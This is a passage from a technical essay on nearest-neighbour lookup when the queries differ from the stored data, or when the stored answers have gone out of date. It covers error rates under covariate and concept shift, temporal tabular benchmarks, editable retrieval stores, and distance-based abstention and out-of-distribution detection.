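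Both factors in the distance term $L^2R^2$ are large here. $R$ is large because good records cover only about 60 years, and $L$ is large for any forecast some months ahead because small differences between two states of the ocean and atmosphere grow quickly. Forecasters had largely given up analogue systems by 2014 because models that simulate the physics or fit statistical patterns were more accurate.

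### From one query to all of them

The bound covers one query at a time. To judge a predictor, we also want to know its average squared error over all the queries it will receive, and how fast that error falls as the store grows. The rates below assume a function with a limited slope, as above, and omit constant factors. The theorems also cover rougher functions, for which the error falls more slowly.

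Without any shift, a larger $k$ reduces the noise term but increases $R$, and the best $k$ gives an average squared error of about $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving this error takes about 2.8 times as much data with one input variable and 64 times as much with ten.

In the mildest kind of shift, queries are nowhere more than $b$ times as dense as stored examples. Pathak and colleagues show that $n$ stored examples are then at least as useful as $n/b$ examples drawn from the query distribution. With $b = 100$, a million stored examples are at least as useful as 10,000 drawn from the query distribution.

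Often no such $b$ exists. Suppose floor area, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has density $3x^2$ in the agent's files, while customers ask about all sizes equally often. The smallest tenth of the range then accounts for one in ten queries but only one in a thousand stored flats. The ratio of query density to stored density, $1/(3x^2)$, grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

#### The transfer exponent

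Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how quickly the store runs out around the queries. Let $P$ be the distribution of stored inputs, $Q$ the distribution of queries, $B(x,r)$ the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $\Delta$ the largest distance between any two inputs. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

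$$P(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; C\,Q(B(x,r))\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

for essentially every query $x$ and every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$. If a limit $b$ exists, $\gamma$ is 0. In the flats example, the region within $r$ of zero holds a share $r$ of the queries and $r^3$ of the store, so the ratio shrinks like $r^2$ and $\gamma$ is 2.

The exponent $\gamma$ depends on the direction of the shift. If stored examples fill a square and queries fall along a line inside it, $\gamma$ is 1. If the stored examples lie along the line and the queries fill the square, most queries have no stored examples within a small enough distance, and $\gamma$ is infinite.

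For yes-or-no questions, Kpotufe and Martinet prove that a transfer exponent of $\gamma$ slows learning as much as $\gamma$ extra input variables would. If queries are spread fairly evenly, $n$ stored examples are about as useful as $n^{(2+d)/(2+d+\gamma)}$ examples from the query distribution. In the flats example, a million old records are about as useful as 4,000 records with the same mix of sizes as the queries. Collecting even a few thousand new labelled examples could therefore help a lot. Kpotufe and Martinet also extend a procedure for choosing which new examples to label. It skips an example if at least $k$ of its $2k$ nearest neighbours already have labels.

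They also prove a matching lower bound on the error. In the worst case, no method can improve on the k-NN rate, even when given the exact distributions of the stored inputs and the queries. Another predictor can do better only by making a further assumption that happens to be right, such as that a linear trend continues.

#### Averaging over the queries

The transfer exponent depends on the worst place a query could fall. In the flats example that is the neighbourhood of zero, although few queries land very close to it. Pathak and colleagues use an average instead:

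$$\rho_h(P,Q) = \int \frac{1}{P(B(x,h))}\,dQ(x).$$

The expected number of stored examples within $h$ of a query is $n\,P(B(x,h))$, and the noise term is $s^2$ divided by the number actually found. Averaged over all queries, the noise therefore contributes about $s^2\rho_h/n$. Their full bound on the average squared error is

$$c\left(L^2h^2 + \frac{\|f\|_\infty^2 + s^2}{n}\,\rho_h(P,Q)\right),$$

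where $c$ is a constant and $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest size $f$ can reach. It appears because fixed-radius prediction returns zero when it finds no neighbours, and can then be wrong by that much.

For the flats, $\rho_h$ grows like $1/h^2$ as the radius $h$ shrinks, and the best radius gives an error of about $n^{-1/2}$. The transfer exponent guarantees only $n^{-2/5}$. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate assumes the same radius everywhere, and a better predictor would improve on it by using a larger radius for tiny flats than for large ones. Zamolodtchikov quotes Ling Zhou and Yuhong Yang's best possible rate for this family of distributions, which is $n^{-3/5}$ here.

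| Basis of the guarantee | Rate | Squared error with a million examples, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer exponent | $n^{-2/5}$ | 0.0040 |
| Average over queries, one radius for all | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0010 |
| Best possible for this shift | $n^{-3/5}$ | 0.00025 |
| No shift | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.00010 |

The first three rows describe the same store and the same queries, so a poor guarantee can come from a crude measure of the shift as well as from a real shortage of neighbours.

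### Long tails and a different $k$ for each query

Some inputs, such as the length of a taxi trip, have no natural maximum. Suppose a taxi firm uses trip length to predict passengers' ratings, from one to five. Trip lengths are exponentially distributed, with an average of 5 km among the stored examples and 10 km among the queries. The ratio of query density to stored density then grows without limit as trips get longer, so both the transfer exponent and $\rho_h$ are infinite. Yet the stored trips clearly help predict the ratings for most of the queries.

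Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, introduced a measure that stays useful here. With $p$ and $q$ for the densities of stored inputs and queries, a pair of distributions has *density ratio exponent* $\gamma$ if

$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)^{\gamma}}\,dx < \infty .$$

Larger values of $\gamma$ are better, unlike with the transfer exponent. If the stored and query distributions are both exponential, the integral is finite whenever $\gamma$ is less than the stored average divided by the query average. This ratio is 0.5 for the taxis.

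They also let $k$ vary. Their predictor estimates the density $\hat p(x)$ around each query from the distance to roughly the $\log n$-th neighbour (about the 14th in a store of a million), and then, leaving out logarithmic factors, sets

$$k(x) \propto \big(n\,\hat p(x)\big)^{2/(2+d)} .$$

In a region where a store with one input is 100 times sparser, this rule uses about 22 times fewer neighbours. $R$ then grows by a factor of 4.6, and the squared error by about 22. With $k$ fixed, $R$ would have grown by a factor of 100, and the distance term alone would have raised the squared error by a factor of 10,000.

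For the taxis, the guaranteed error falls at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ with a separate $k$ for each query and close to $n^{-1/3}$ with a single $k$. With a million trips, these rates give roughly 0.001 and 0.01. If the queries averaged less than 7.5 km, the guaranteed error with a separate $k$ for each query would fall as fast as it would with no shift. A single $k$ has that guarantee only if the queries average no more than 2.5 km, half the average of the stored trips.

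These are averages, and a low average error is compatible with useless predictions for the longest trips. In a store of a million, the longest trip is likely to be around 69 km, and about one query in 1,000 is longer. That share is $n^{-1/2}$, the same as the rate, because the error on those queries need not shrink. The theorem assumes that $f$ is bounded, as ratings are, so a prediction for a 150 km trip can be wrong by only a few points. With 100 million trips in the store, only one query in 10,000 would be longer than any stored trip, but k-NN would still have no close neighbour for those queries.

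#### The transfer function

Zamolodtchikov's 2026 theory settles how good these rates are. It treats the integral above as a function of $\gamma$, the *transfer function*:

$$\mathcal{T}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\big[p(X)^{-\gamma}\big].$$

This quantity is large when many queries fall where there are few stored examples. Let $\gamma^*$ be the point at which it becomes infinite. Using stored examples alone, k-NN with a varying $k$ achieves an error of about $n^{-\min(\gamma^*,\,2/(2+d))}$, and no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

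The theory also covers a store that mixes old examples with some from the query distribution. The mixture often does about as well as the better of its two parts, but it can do better than both. Suppose the taxi firm adds 10,000 rated trips from the new mix to its million old ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the old trips alone give an error of 0.001 and the new ones alone 0.0022, while together they give 0.00046. This happens because the predictor relies mainly on whichever set is denser around the query. The old trips are denser up to about 53 km, and the new ones are denser beyond that.

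Zamolodtchikov assumes that the number of examples in a small ball is always roughly proportional to the density at its centre. This assumption rules out bell curves and the flats example, whose density falls to zero at one end.

### When one neighbour is enough

In ordinary prediction, using a single neighbour ($k = 1$) is usually a poor choice, because the prediction inherits all the noise in that neighbour's label. In *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024) describe a use of lookup for which $k = 1$ is optimal. They give each unlabelled input from the new distribution the label of its nearest labelled example from the old one. They then use the newly labelled data to estimate an average or to train another model suited to the new distribution.

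With $n$ old examples and $m$ new inputs, the error of an estimated average (not squared this time) is of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

whereas a single k-NN prediction has an error of order $(k/n)^{1/d} + 1/\sqrt k$. In the formula for the average, $k$ appears only in the distance term, so the smallest $k$ is best.

The noise term no longer depends on $k$ because the averaging happens later, across the new inputs. Suppose the agent wants the average value of 1,000 flats and prices each from its single closest sale. Any one price may be off by £20,000 through noise, but if each flat has a different closest sale, the noise in the average is only about £630. Using more neighbours per flat would reduce the noise in the average only slightly and bring in less similar flats. But averaging won't correct an error that all the prices share, as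 when every flat is larger than any sold before.

Portier and colleagues assume that the old examples cover the whole range of new inputs with at least some minimum density. Viel removes this condition and allows the new inputs to have a longer tail than the old ones, within a limit. For the taxis, the result would hold as long as the new trips averaged less than 10 km, which is twice the old average. Viel's method also ignores neighbours beyond a set radius and enters a zero instead. The justification is that if $f$ could be any smooth function, examples that are all far from a query give no relevant information about its answer.

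### Queries that stay outside

All the rates so far depend on neighbours getting arbitrarily close to the query as the store grows. If the query is a fixed distance outside the support, no neighbour can be closer than that distance. In the earlier example of eleven points on the line $y = 2x$, the third neighbour of a query at $x = 3$ is 2.2 away. With $L = 2$, the error bound is 4.4, and the actual error is 4.2 if the line continues. Adding a million examples between 0 and 1 would only reduce the third neighbour's distance to about 2 and the bound to about 4. This bound also assumes that the slope never exceeds 2 between the data and the query, and the store has no examples there to test this.

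If queries can fall at a distance from every point of the support, the transfer exponent is infinite, and so is $\rho_h$ for any radius smaller than the gap. Zamolodtchikov and Hang note that when the supports of $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap, the worst-case error stays above a constant however many examples the store holds. Kpotufe and Martinet extend their guarantee to this case, but only by adding an error term for the mismatch.

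Questions with a yes-or-no answer leave more room, since the predictor only has to pick the likelier answer. Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, modify the measure of Pathak and colleagues so that a query outside the support can borrow the density of a nearby point $x'$ inside it. With $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the correct answer is "yes", and $L$ now for the most that $\eta$ can change per unit of distance, the borrowing is allowed if

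$$2L\,\rho(x,x') < \left|\eta(x) - \tfrac12\right| ,$$

where $\rho(x,x')$ is the distance between the two points. This ensures that both have the same likelier answer. With $L = 1$, a query whose answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 can borrow from up to 0.2 away, and one with probability 0.6 from only 0.05 away. If the modified measure doesn't grow too fast as the radius shrinks, the error again falls to that of the best possible rule as the store grows.

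Fujikawa and colleagues wanted to explain why systems trained on one kind of image, such as clip art, can often recognise the same objects in photographs, but their experiments use synthetic data, where they know $\eta$ everywhere. A designer with a real store can't check the condition, because it depends on how clear-cut the correct answer is at the query, where there are no examples. Like the others, this guarantee assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't apply if the correct answers have changed since they were stored.

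## When close neighbours carry outdated answers

Suppose a railway station opens and every flat in the town gains £40,000 in value. A customer then asks an estate agent to value a 60-square-metre flat, and the agent's files hold ten sales of flats of almost exactly that size, all from before the station opened. These neighbours are very close and have similar prices, but the prediction based on them is about £40,000 too low.

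This is concept shift, which the error bounds so far exclude. Write $f_{\text{old}}$ for the function behind the stored answers and $f_{\text{new}}$ for the current one. k-NN estimates the old function, so the gap between the two adds to its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f_{\text{new}}(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \big(LR + |f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)|\big)^2 + \frac{s^2}{k} .$$

With the agent's earlier figures ($k = 10$ and a tenth neighbour that differs by 1 square metre), the limit on the typical error rises from about £7,500 to about £44,500. Adding more old sales would only bring the prediction closer to the old price.

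A distance check gives no warning here because it measures $R$, which is tiny. Monitoring the queries doesn't help either, because under pure concept shift customers ask about the same flats as before. Detecting the change requires new sale prices.

The agent could add the sale date to the inputs. If prices rise by £10,000 a year, a year-old sale is as misleading as the sale of a flat 2.5 square metres too small. But every query comes later than every stored sale, so adding time as an input puts all queries outside the range of the data, where k-NN can repeat the latest prices but can't continue a trend.

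### Testing on later data

Many standard tests can't detect this problem. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) note in *TabReD* that k-NN on the coordinates works very well on a popular dataset of Californian house prices from the 1990 US census. But the data has no dates, so nobody can check how well the stored prices would have predicted later ones. Of the 100 datasets they reviewed, 53 had no other serious fault but could have drifted over time, and only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for drift.

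Researchers usually split data collected over time at random into stored examples and queries. A query from March then has stored neighbours from the same March, which a system in real use would not have. One dataset, on how many comments Facebook posts attract, contains the same items at several points in time, and a retrieval model's extreme improvements on it came from using these repeats.

TabReD is a collection of eight industrial datasets with dated examples. They cover Moscow house prices, insurance sales, discount offers, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, car journey times and air temperature. The versions used in the experiments have between 20,000 and 605,000 examples, with 98 to 1,026 inputs per example. The oldest examples are used for training, later ones for choosing settings, and the most recent for testing.

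Rubachev and colleagues tested two retrieval models, TabR and ModernNCA, on TabReD. Both models learn an embedding and predict from the query's neighbours in that space. They had clearly beaten strong tree-based methods on earlier benchmarks, but on TabReD they did worse on average than a plain neural network. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Model | Average rank on eight datasets | Error on house prices | Error on temperature |
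|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks with number embeddings | 2.4 | 0.2381 | 1.4953 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.2419 | 1.4671 |
| Plain neural network | 5.0 | 0.2508 | 1.5470 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.2593 | 1.5062 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.2820 | 1.4666 |
| Linear model | 8.8 | 0.2509 | 1.7679 |

TabR did worse than a linear formula at predicting house prices, but ranked second among all the models tested at predicting temperature. We would expect this if outdated answers were the problem, because the link between weather measurements and temperature is much more stable than a housing market.

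Another possible explanation is that TabReD's datasets have far more inputs than earlier benchmarks, and many of them are noisy or overlap, which can spoil the choice of neighbours even if no answer has changed. Rubachev and colleagues suspect both causes. A further experiment compares random and time-ordered splits of the same datasets, keeping the inputs fixed. With random splits, TabR beat the plain neural network on cooking times and insurance sales, and even beat XGBoost on temperature, so time order does matter. But the time-ordered splits also shrank XGBoost's lead over the neural networks on most of the datasets, so the effect was not limited to retrieval models.

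### How much came from an old store

A retrieval model takes its neighbours from its training examples. TabReD's original setup used the newest data before the test period only to choose settings, so the models could not retrieve neighbours from it. They had to make predictions for the test period using examples that ended some time before it began.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test period fixed and changed only how the earlier data was divided. They distinguish *training lag*, the time between the last training example and the test period, from *validation bias*, which arises when the examples used to choose settings are much closer in time to the training data than the test data is. Selection then favours settings that work only for the near future.

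One experiment isolated the lag by holding the validation and test sets constant and moving the training data closer to the test period. Three models improved by 1.62% on average, and ModernNCA improved most, by 2.19%. Reducing the validation bias gave an average improvement of only 0.59%.

The effect varies widely between the datasets in these averages. On house prices, removing the lag cut ModernNCA's error by 14%, compared with 10% and 5% for the two models without retrieval. House prices account for about four fifths of ModernNCA's average gain. On temperature, its error rose slightly. Recent answers help a lookup when the answers change quickly, but in most of these datasets they change slowly.

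Cai and Ye then tried two ways of dividing all the earlier data into training and validation sets. One divides it randomly, which puts some of the newest examples in the training set. The other trains on the newest data and validates on the oldest. This works if the data changes at a similar pace throughout, because predicting a period before the training data is then about as hard as predicting one after it. Both methods improved scores by about 2.2% on average across all models, but the random division made the results much less stable, increasing their standard deviation by 154%, compared with 17% for the other method.

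These errors on house prices differ somewhat from those in the original benchmark because Cai and Ye standardised how the models encode their inputs.

| Model | Original division | Random division | Newest data for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabR | 0.2676 | 0.2384 | 0.2370 |
| ModernNCA | 0.2526 | 0.2299 | 0.2325 |
| Plain neural network | 0.2802 | 0.2509 | 0.2641 |
| XGBoost | 0.2475 | 0.2298 | 0.2262 |

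Both retrieval models recovered a lot of accuracy, but so did XGBoost. TabR's error was 8% higher than XGBoost's in the original split and 5% higher when the newest data was included in training. ModernNCA's error was 2% higher than XGBoost's in the original split and 3% higher with the newest data, though the two matched under the random split. Much of the loss on house prices therefore came from keeping the newest answers out of training, which hurt every model in the table, and the part specific to retrieval seems small.

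The wider results are less clear than Cai and Ye's summary suggests. The retrieval models gained most from the random division on the paper's main measure, which drops each model's best and worst dataset. In the plain averages, however, ModernNCA gained 2.5% and TabR 2.0%, close to the 2.2% for all models. The plain neural network gained 4.3%, partly because of the loan data, where it did little better than chance. Even after the random division, TabR's average rank was 8.0, compared with 4.8 for ModernNCA and 3.1 for XGBoost.

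*Beyond IID* (2026), a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, found that choosing settings on separate time periods, or on separate groups such as different hospitals, worked better on average than choosing them on random samples. This seems to contradict the case for random validation. However, the newest training data in that benchmark contributes to the final predictions either way, so the comparison concerns only validation and does not affect the finding about training lag.

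Cai and Ye also gave the models the date. ModernNCA got very slightly worse when the date was a plain number, but improved by 0.3% when they encoded it as daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles plus a trend. Like the sine and cosine inputs earlier, the cycles help because they give a query from next January stored neighbours from past Januaries.

### Choosing more varied neighbours

If the closest examples are out of date, a retrieval-based predictor might do better with a wider selection. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TabDivER* on TabPFN and three other models that predict from a set of stored rows. They call it "retrieval drift" when the labels of similar rows diverge over time.

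Their method picks rows one at a time. Each candidate $c$ gets the score

$$\lambda \cdot \text{sim}(q, c) - (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{penalty}(c),$$

where $\text{sim}(q,c)$ is its cosine similarity to the query. The penalty is high if the candidate closely resembles a row already chosen or sits in a crowded part of the data. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts to each query. On six of the TabReD datasets, split by time, the results were mixed:

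| Model | How it normally gets its rows | Accuracy, before → after | $R^2$, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v2 | No retrieval, small set of rows | 84.4% → 85.0% | 0.495 → 0.508 |
| TabDPT | Nearest neighbours | 84.6% → 85.9% | 0.509 → 0.517 |
| TabICL | No retrieval, large set of rows | 86.0% → 85.6% | not applicable |
| LimiX | Retrieval by learned attention | 86.7% → 86.5% | 0.532 → 0.532 |

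TabDPT is the closest of the four to a k-NN lookup, and it gained the most accuracy. Gu and colleagues explain that TabDPT tends to retrieve outdated rows, and a more varied selection offsets this. TabICL already uses a broad sample, so selecting rows disrupts that coverage, and they think the extra variety adds noise for LimiX.

The explanation for TabDPT is doubtful. On 72 ordinary classification datasets with no time split, the same method raised TabDPT's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.3 points here. Variety seems to help this model whether or not the stored answers are outdated. The method also ignores dates, so it includes fresher rows only by chance. If every stored sale predates the railway station, a more varied set of sales will still give outdated prices.

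### Editing the store

When answers change, the obvious remedy is to update the store. A lookup needs only new entries, which the next query can use, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned over millions of parameters and needs more training to update.

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built a classifier that labels a new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in a store of labelled examples. The store holds the label and embedding of each of the 1.28 million photos in the ImageNet training set. A fixed neural network, DinoV2, computes the embeddings. Each neighbour's vote has a weight of $1/(2 + \text{rank})$, so closer neighbours count for more.

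To test adding new categories, they put images of 64 of them into the store without any training. The system then labelled 87.4% of new images from those categories correctly, and its accuracy on the original 1,000 categories stayed at 83.6%. In another test, the store held 50 pictures each of 9,999 plant and animal species, and they gradually added pictures of one more. Five to ten pictures were enough for a large improvement. With no pictures of the new species, the system still named the right genus 35.2% of the time, because the species resembled its relatives.

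Removing an entry is just as quick, but may not remove all of its influence. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, point out that deletion fails if the embedding network also trained on the deleted image. They avoided this by training the network only on abstract patterns generated by simple programs, so that real photos were only in the store. The resulting system was less accurate. On ImageNet their best version scored 37.9%, compared with 47.3% for a network trained on photos of places and 68.9% for one trained on ImageNet itself.

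TabR and ModernNCA learn their embeddings from the stored answers, so deleting outdated answers, such as old house sales, doesn't change the distances they helped to set.

Geirhos and colleagues also used each stored image as a query against the rest of the store and counted how often each neighbour contributed to a wrong label. Giving unreliable neighbours less weight raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%, while deleting them raised it only to 83.7%.

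This procedure finds entries that differ from their neighbours, which works for mislabelled photos but could backfire under concept shift. If the agent's files hold 1,000 sales from before the station and 50 from after it, the old sales predict one another well and the new ones look like errors. The procedure would then give less weight to the new sales, even though only they have correct prices.

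#### Results on shifted images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the system on images that differ from the stored photos. The table compares the system's results with those of a linear classifier trained on the same kind of embedding.

| Test images | Trained classifier | Store of ImageNet photos | Billion-scale store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that earlier classifiers got wrong | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
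| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| Sketches | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| New photos similar to the originals | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |

A lookup is not more accurate on unfamiliar inputs just because it is easy to edit. When both methods used the same photos, the trained classifier was more accurate than the lookup on three of the four sets, twice by more than 11 points. Adding machine-labelled images to the store improved the lookup on every set, but the enlarged version beat the classifier only on sketches.

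These tests involve covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answers do not, as when a photo of a cat is replaced by a sketch of one. The additions to the store filled gaps rather than replacing answers that had become false. The tests therefore provide no evidence on changed answers.

### What an edit requires

Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, studied models whose parameters never change and which adapt only through their stored examples. The models reread these examples for every prediction. As each new row arrives, the model predicts its answer, and then the true answer is added to the store.

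One of the streams simulates pure concept shift. The rule that labels its 30,000 loan applicants switches three times, while the mix of applicants stays the same. TabICL was right 93.8% of the time with the newest 500 examples in the store and 93.5% with the newest 1,000, presumably because more of the examples in the larger store followed an old rule. On fifty years of weather records, the larger store was slightly better (81.8% against 81.4%). Both differences are small but in the expected direction.

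Discarding the oldest example worked about as well as more complex rules, such as the one in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026), which keeps recent and uncertain examples and removes redundant ones. On the loan and weather streams, the choice of rule changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points across the store sizes tested.

How often the store was updated could matter far more. On a stream of smart-meter readings, TabICL had to identify which of ten households a day's electricity use came from. It was right 90.6% of the time when each new example was added to the store at once, and 71.0% when the store was updated only after every 1,000 examples. On the loan stream, the same change reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Verma and colleagues found that late answers also reduced accuracy for every kind of model they tested.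 A store can only be as current as the latest correct answers, which may take years to arrive for loan defaults.

An edit also has to deal with the old entries. If the agent adds the 50 new sales but leaves the 1,000 old ones, fewer than one in ten of a typical flat's neighbours will be new, so the prediction will rise by only about £1,900, when it needs to rise by £40,000.

Deleting the old sales removes the shift but leaves the store 21 times sparser. With floor area as the only input, the tenth neighbour is then about 21 square metres away instead of 1, and the worst-case error from distance grows from £4,000 to £84,000.

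Correcting the old prices is better. For each new sale, the agent can subtract the average price of the ten nearest old sales from the new price. The average of those 50 differences estimates the effect of the station to within about £3,000. Adding that amount to every old price keeps all the stored sales useful.

This works only if the station raised all prices equally. More likely, flats within walking distance gained a lot and the rest gained little. Floor area can't separate the two groups, so the agent would have to add distance to the station as an input and collect enough new sales at each distance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that strong shifts may similarly require a new embedding as well as new entries. Changing the embedding involves the retraining that editing the store was supposed to avoid.

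## Can distance warn that an answer is unreliable?

A lookup measures the distance from the query to the examples it uses every time it answers. The elephant's neighbours voted unanimously for "rat", but even the nearest was almost five tonnes lighter, and a system that checked this distance could have declined to answer. Much of the case for using lookup on far queries rests on this check, because the answers may be poor and the check would show which ones to withhold.

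Let $r_k(x)$ be the distance from the query to its $k$-th nearest stored example. The rule is to answer if $r_k(x) \le \tau$ and decline otherwise. For $N$ test queries with known answers, each threshold $\tau$ gives a coverage and an error rate among the queries answered:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_k(x_i) \le \tau], \qquad \text{error}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[r_k(x_i) \le \tau]\;\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[r_k(x_i) \le \tau]} .$$

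Increasing $\tau$ produces a curve of error against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses the same formulas with a confidence score in place of distance. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea of a predictor that may abstain to Chow's 1970 work.

Suppose the estate agent's predictor values ten flats, and a valuation counts as wrong if it is more than 10% off. In order of increasing distance, the valuations are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

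| Flats valued, nearest first | Error using distance | Error if distance had no link to mistakes | Error with a perfect warning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Researchers often summarize the whole curve with one number, the *AUROC*. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a larger distance than a randomly chosen right one. Here that happens in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Researchers also use the AUROC for a different task, measuring how well distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

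### Thresholds in a working cache

Semantic caches provide real curves of this kind. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* tested three similarity thresholds on chatbot prompts and on short search queries:

| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: answered / error rate | Search queries: answered / error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% / 11.4% | 85.6% / 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% / 5.16% | 28.1% / 4.66% |
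| 0.99 | 36.1% / 2.68% | 10.9% / 1.37% |

A stricter threshold lowers the error rate in both columns, but the error rate at a given threshold depends on the type of query. At 0.80, it is three times as high on search queries as on chatbot prompts, because short strings of keywords produce more pairs that look alike but need different answers. If the error rates are shares of all queries, including those the cache declined, they understate how often the cache's answers are wrong. For chatbot prompts, about 7% of answers would then be wrong at both 0.97 and 0.99, so the stricter setting would halve the number of answers without making them more reliable.

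A similarity threshold chosen for one embedding model does not carry over to another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) started with a cosine threshold of 0.55, the typical similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour under the small model MiniLM. Under gte-base, the average similarity between two random queries was above 0.55, so almost any stored answer would have counted as a match. The equivalent threshold for gte-base was 0.85. This adjustment makes the two caches comparably strict, but does not show that either returns valid answers.

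### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Often nobody has a set of far queries with known answers, so there is no curve from which to choose a threshold. Researchers have therefore mostly worked on the easier problem of detecting inputs that differ from the training data, called out-of-distribution detection.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) adds a nearest-neighbour lookup to an ordinary neural network. Each layer of the network produces its own embedding of an image. The method finds the nearest training images at every layer and counts how many have labels that differ from the network's prediction. It then compares this count with the counts for examples held back from training to produce a *credibility* score. On rotated or otherwise transformed images, and on images from categories absent from training, credibility was below 10%, while the plain network's confidence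 was between 20% and 50%.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use only distance to detect unfamiliar images, ignoring the neighbours' labels. They take an image's embedding from the network's second-to-last layer, rescale it to length 1, and measure its distance to the $k$-th nearest training image. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images fall below it, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

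In their largest test, the familiar images came from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar ones came from four collections that shared no categories with ImageNet. The detector wrongly accepted 38.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, ranging from 15.6% for close-ups of textures to 59.2% for photographs of places. A rival method that fits a bell curve to each category accepted 63.2% on average with the same network.

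These results depended heavily on the embedding. The network had used *contrastive* training, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes others apart. With ordinary training, the detector accepted 54.7%. Without rescaling the embeddings to length 1, the share rose by 61 percentage points, so the detector accepted nearly everything. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, so without rescaling they lie far apart and look unfamiliar.

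Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use distance. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour is large where stored examples are sparse, so it can be used to estimate their density. If unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere that familiar ones are rare, a threshold on this distance matches the best possible rule for the estimated densities. This assumption excludes the difficult case, in which unfamiliar inputs fall among the familiar ones.

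### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

In the ImageNet test, the network had no correct label for any unfamiliar image, so it got every one of them wrong. Unfamiliarity and error usually don't coincide so exactly. A sketch of a cat is unlike any stored photograph, but "cat" is still the right answer. The predicted price of a flat can be wrong even when the flat closely resembles stored examples, because their prices are outdated.

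*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has confused detecting unfamiliar inputs with handling them correctly. Many users want a model that handles images from a new hospital correctly, and a warning that the hospital is new doesn't give them that. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most other unfamiliar categories, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar categories fell by more than 10%.

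Other recent work also indicates that the tasks differ. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting a model's own mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate the two tasks separately, although a system in use has to do both at once.

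#### Security flaws in code

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) measure both tasks on the same data in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They collected 8,065 pairs of code fragments, each with a version containing a security flaw and its repaired version, and trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to identify the flawed ones. Some of the test code came from software projects absent from training, some had flaws disclosed in a later year, and some had unfamiliar kinds of repair.

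Distance to the nearest training example separated the unfamiliar groups from familiar code with an AUROC of up to 0.739. For separating wrong answers from right ones, the AUROC was only 0.593. Their figures imply this curve for a classifier that declines the most distant code:

| Share of fragments classified, nearest first | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6% |
| 30% | 28.4% |
| 60% | about 33% |
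| 100% | 38.6% |

Distance does help predict errors, and the classifier is much more reliable on the closest tenth of the code than on the rest. But even after refusing 70% of the code, it gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong, compared with half for guessing.

Code with later flaws lay farthest from the training data on average, yet the classifier was right more often on it (57.4%) than on code from unseen projects (51.7%), which lay closer. The repaired code from those projects tended to be closer to flawed training examples than to repaired ones, so the classifier raised false alarms on about half of it.

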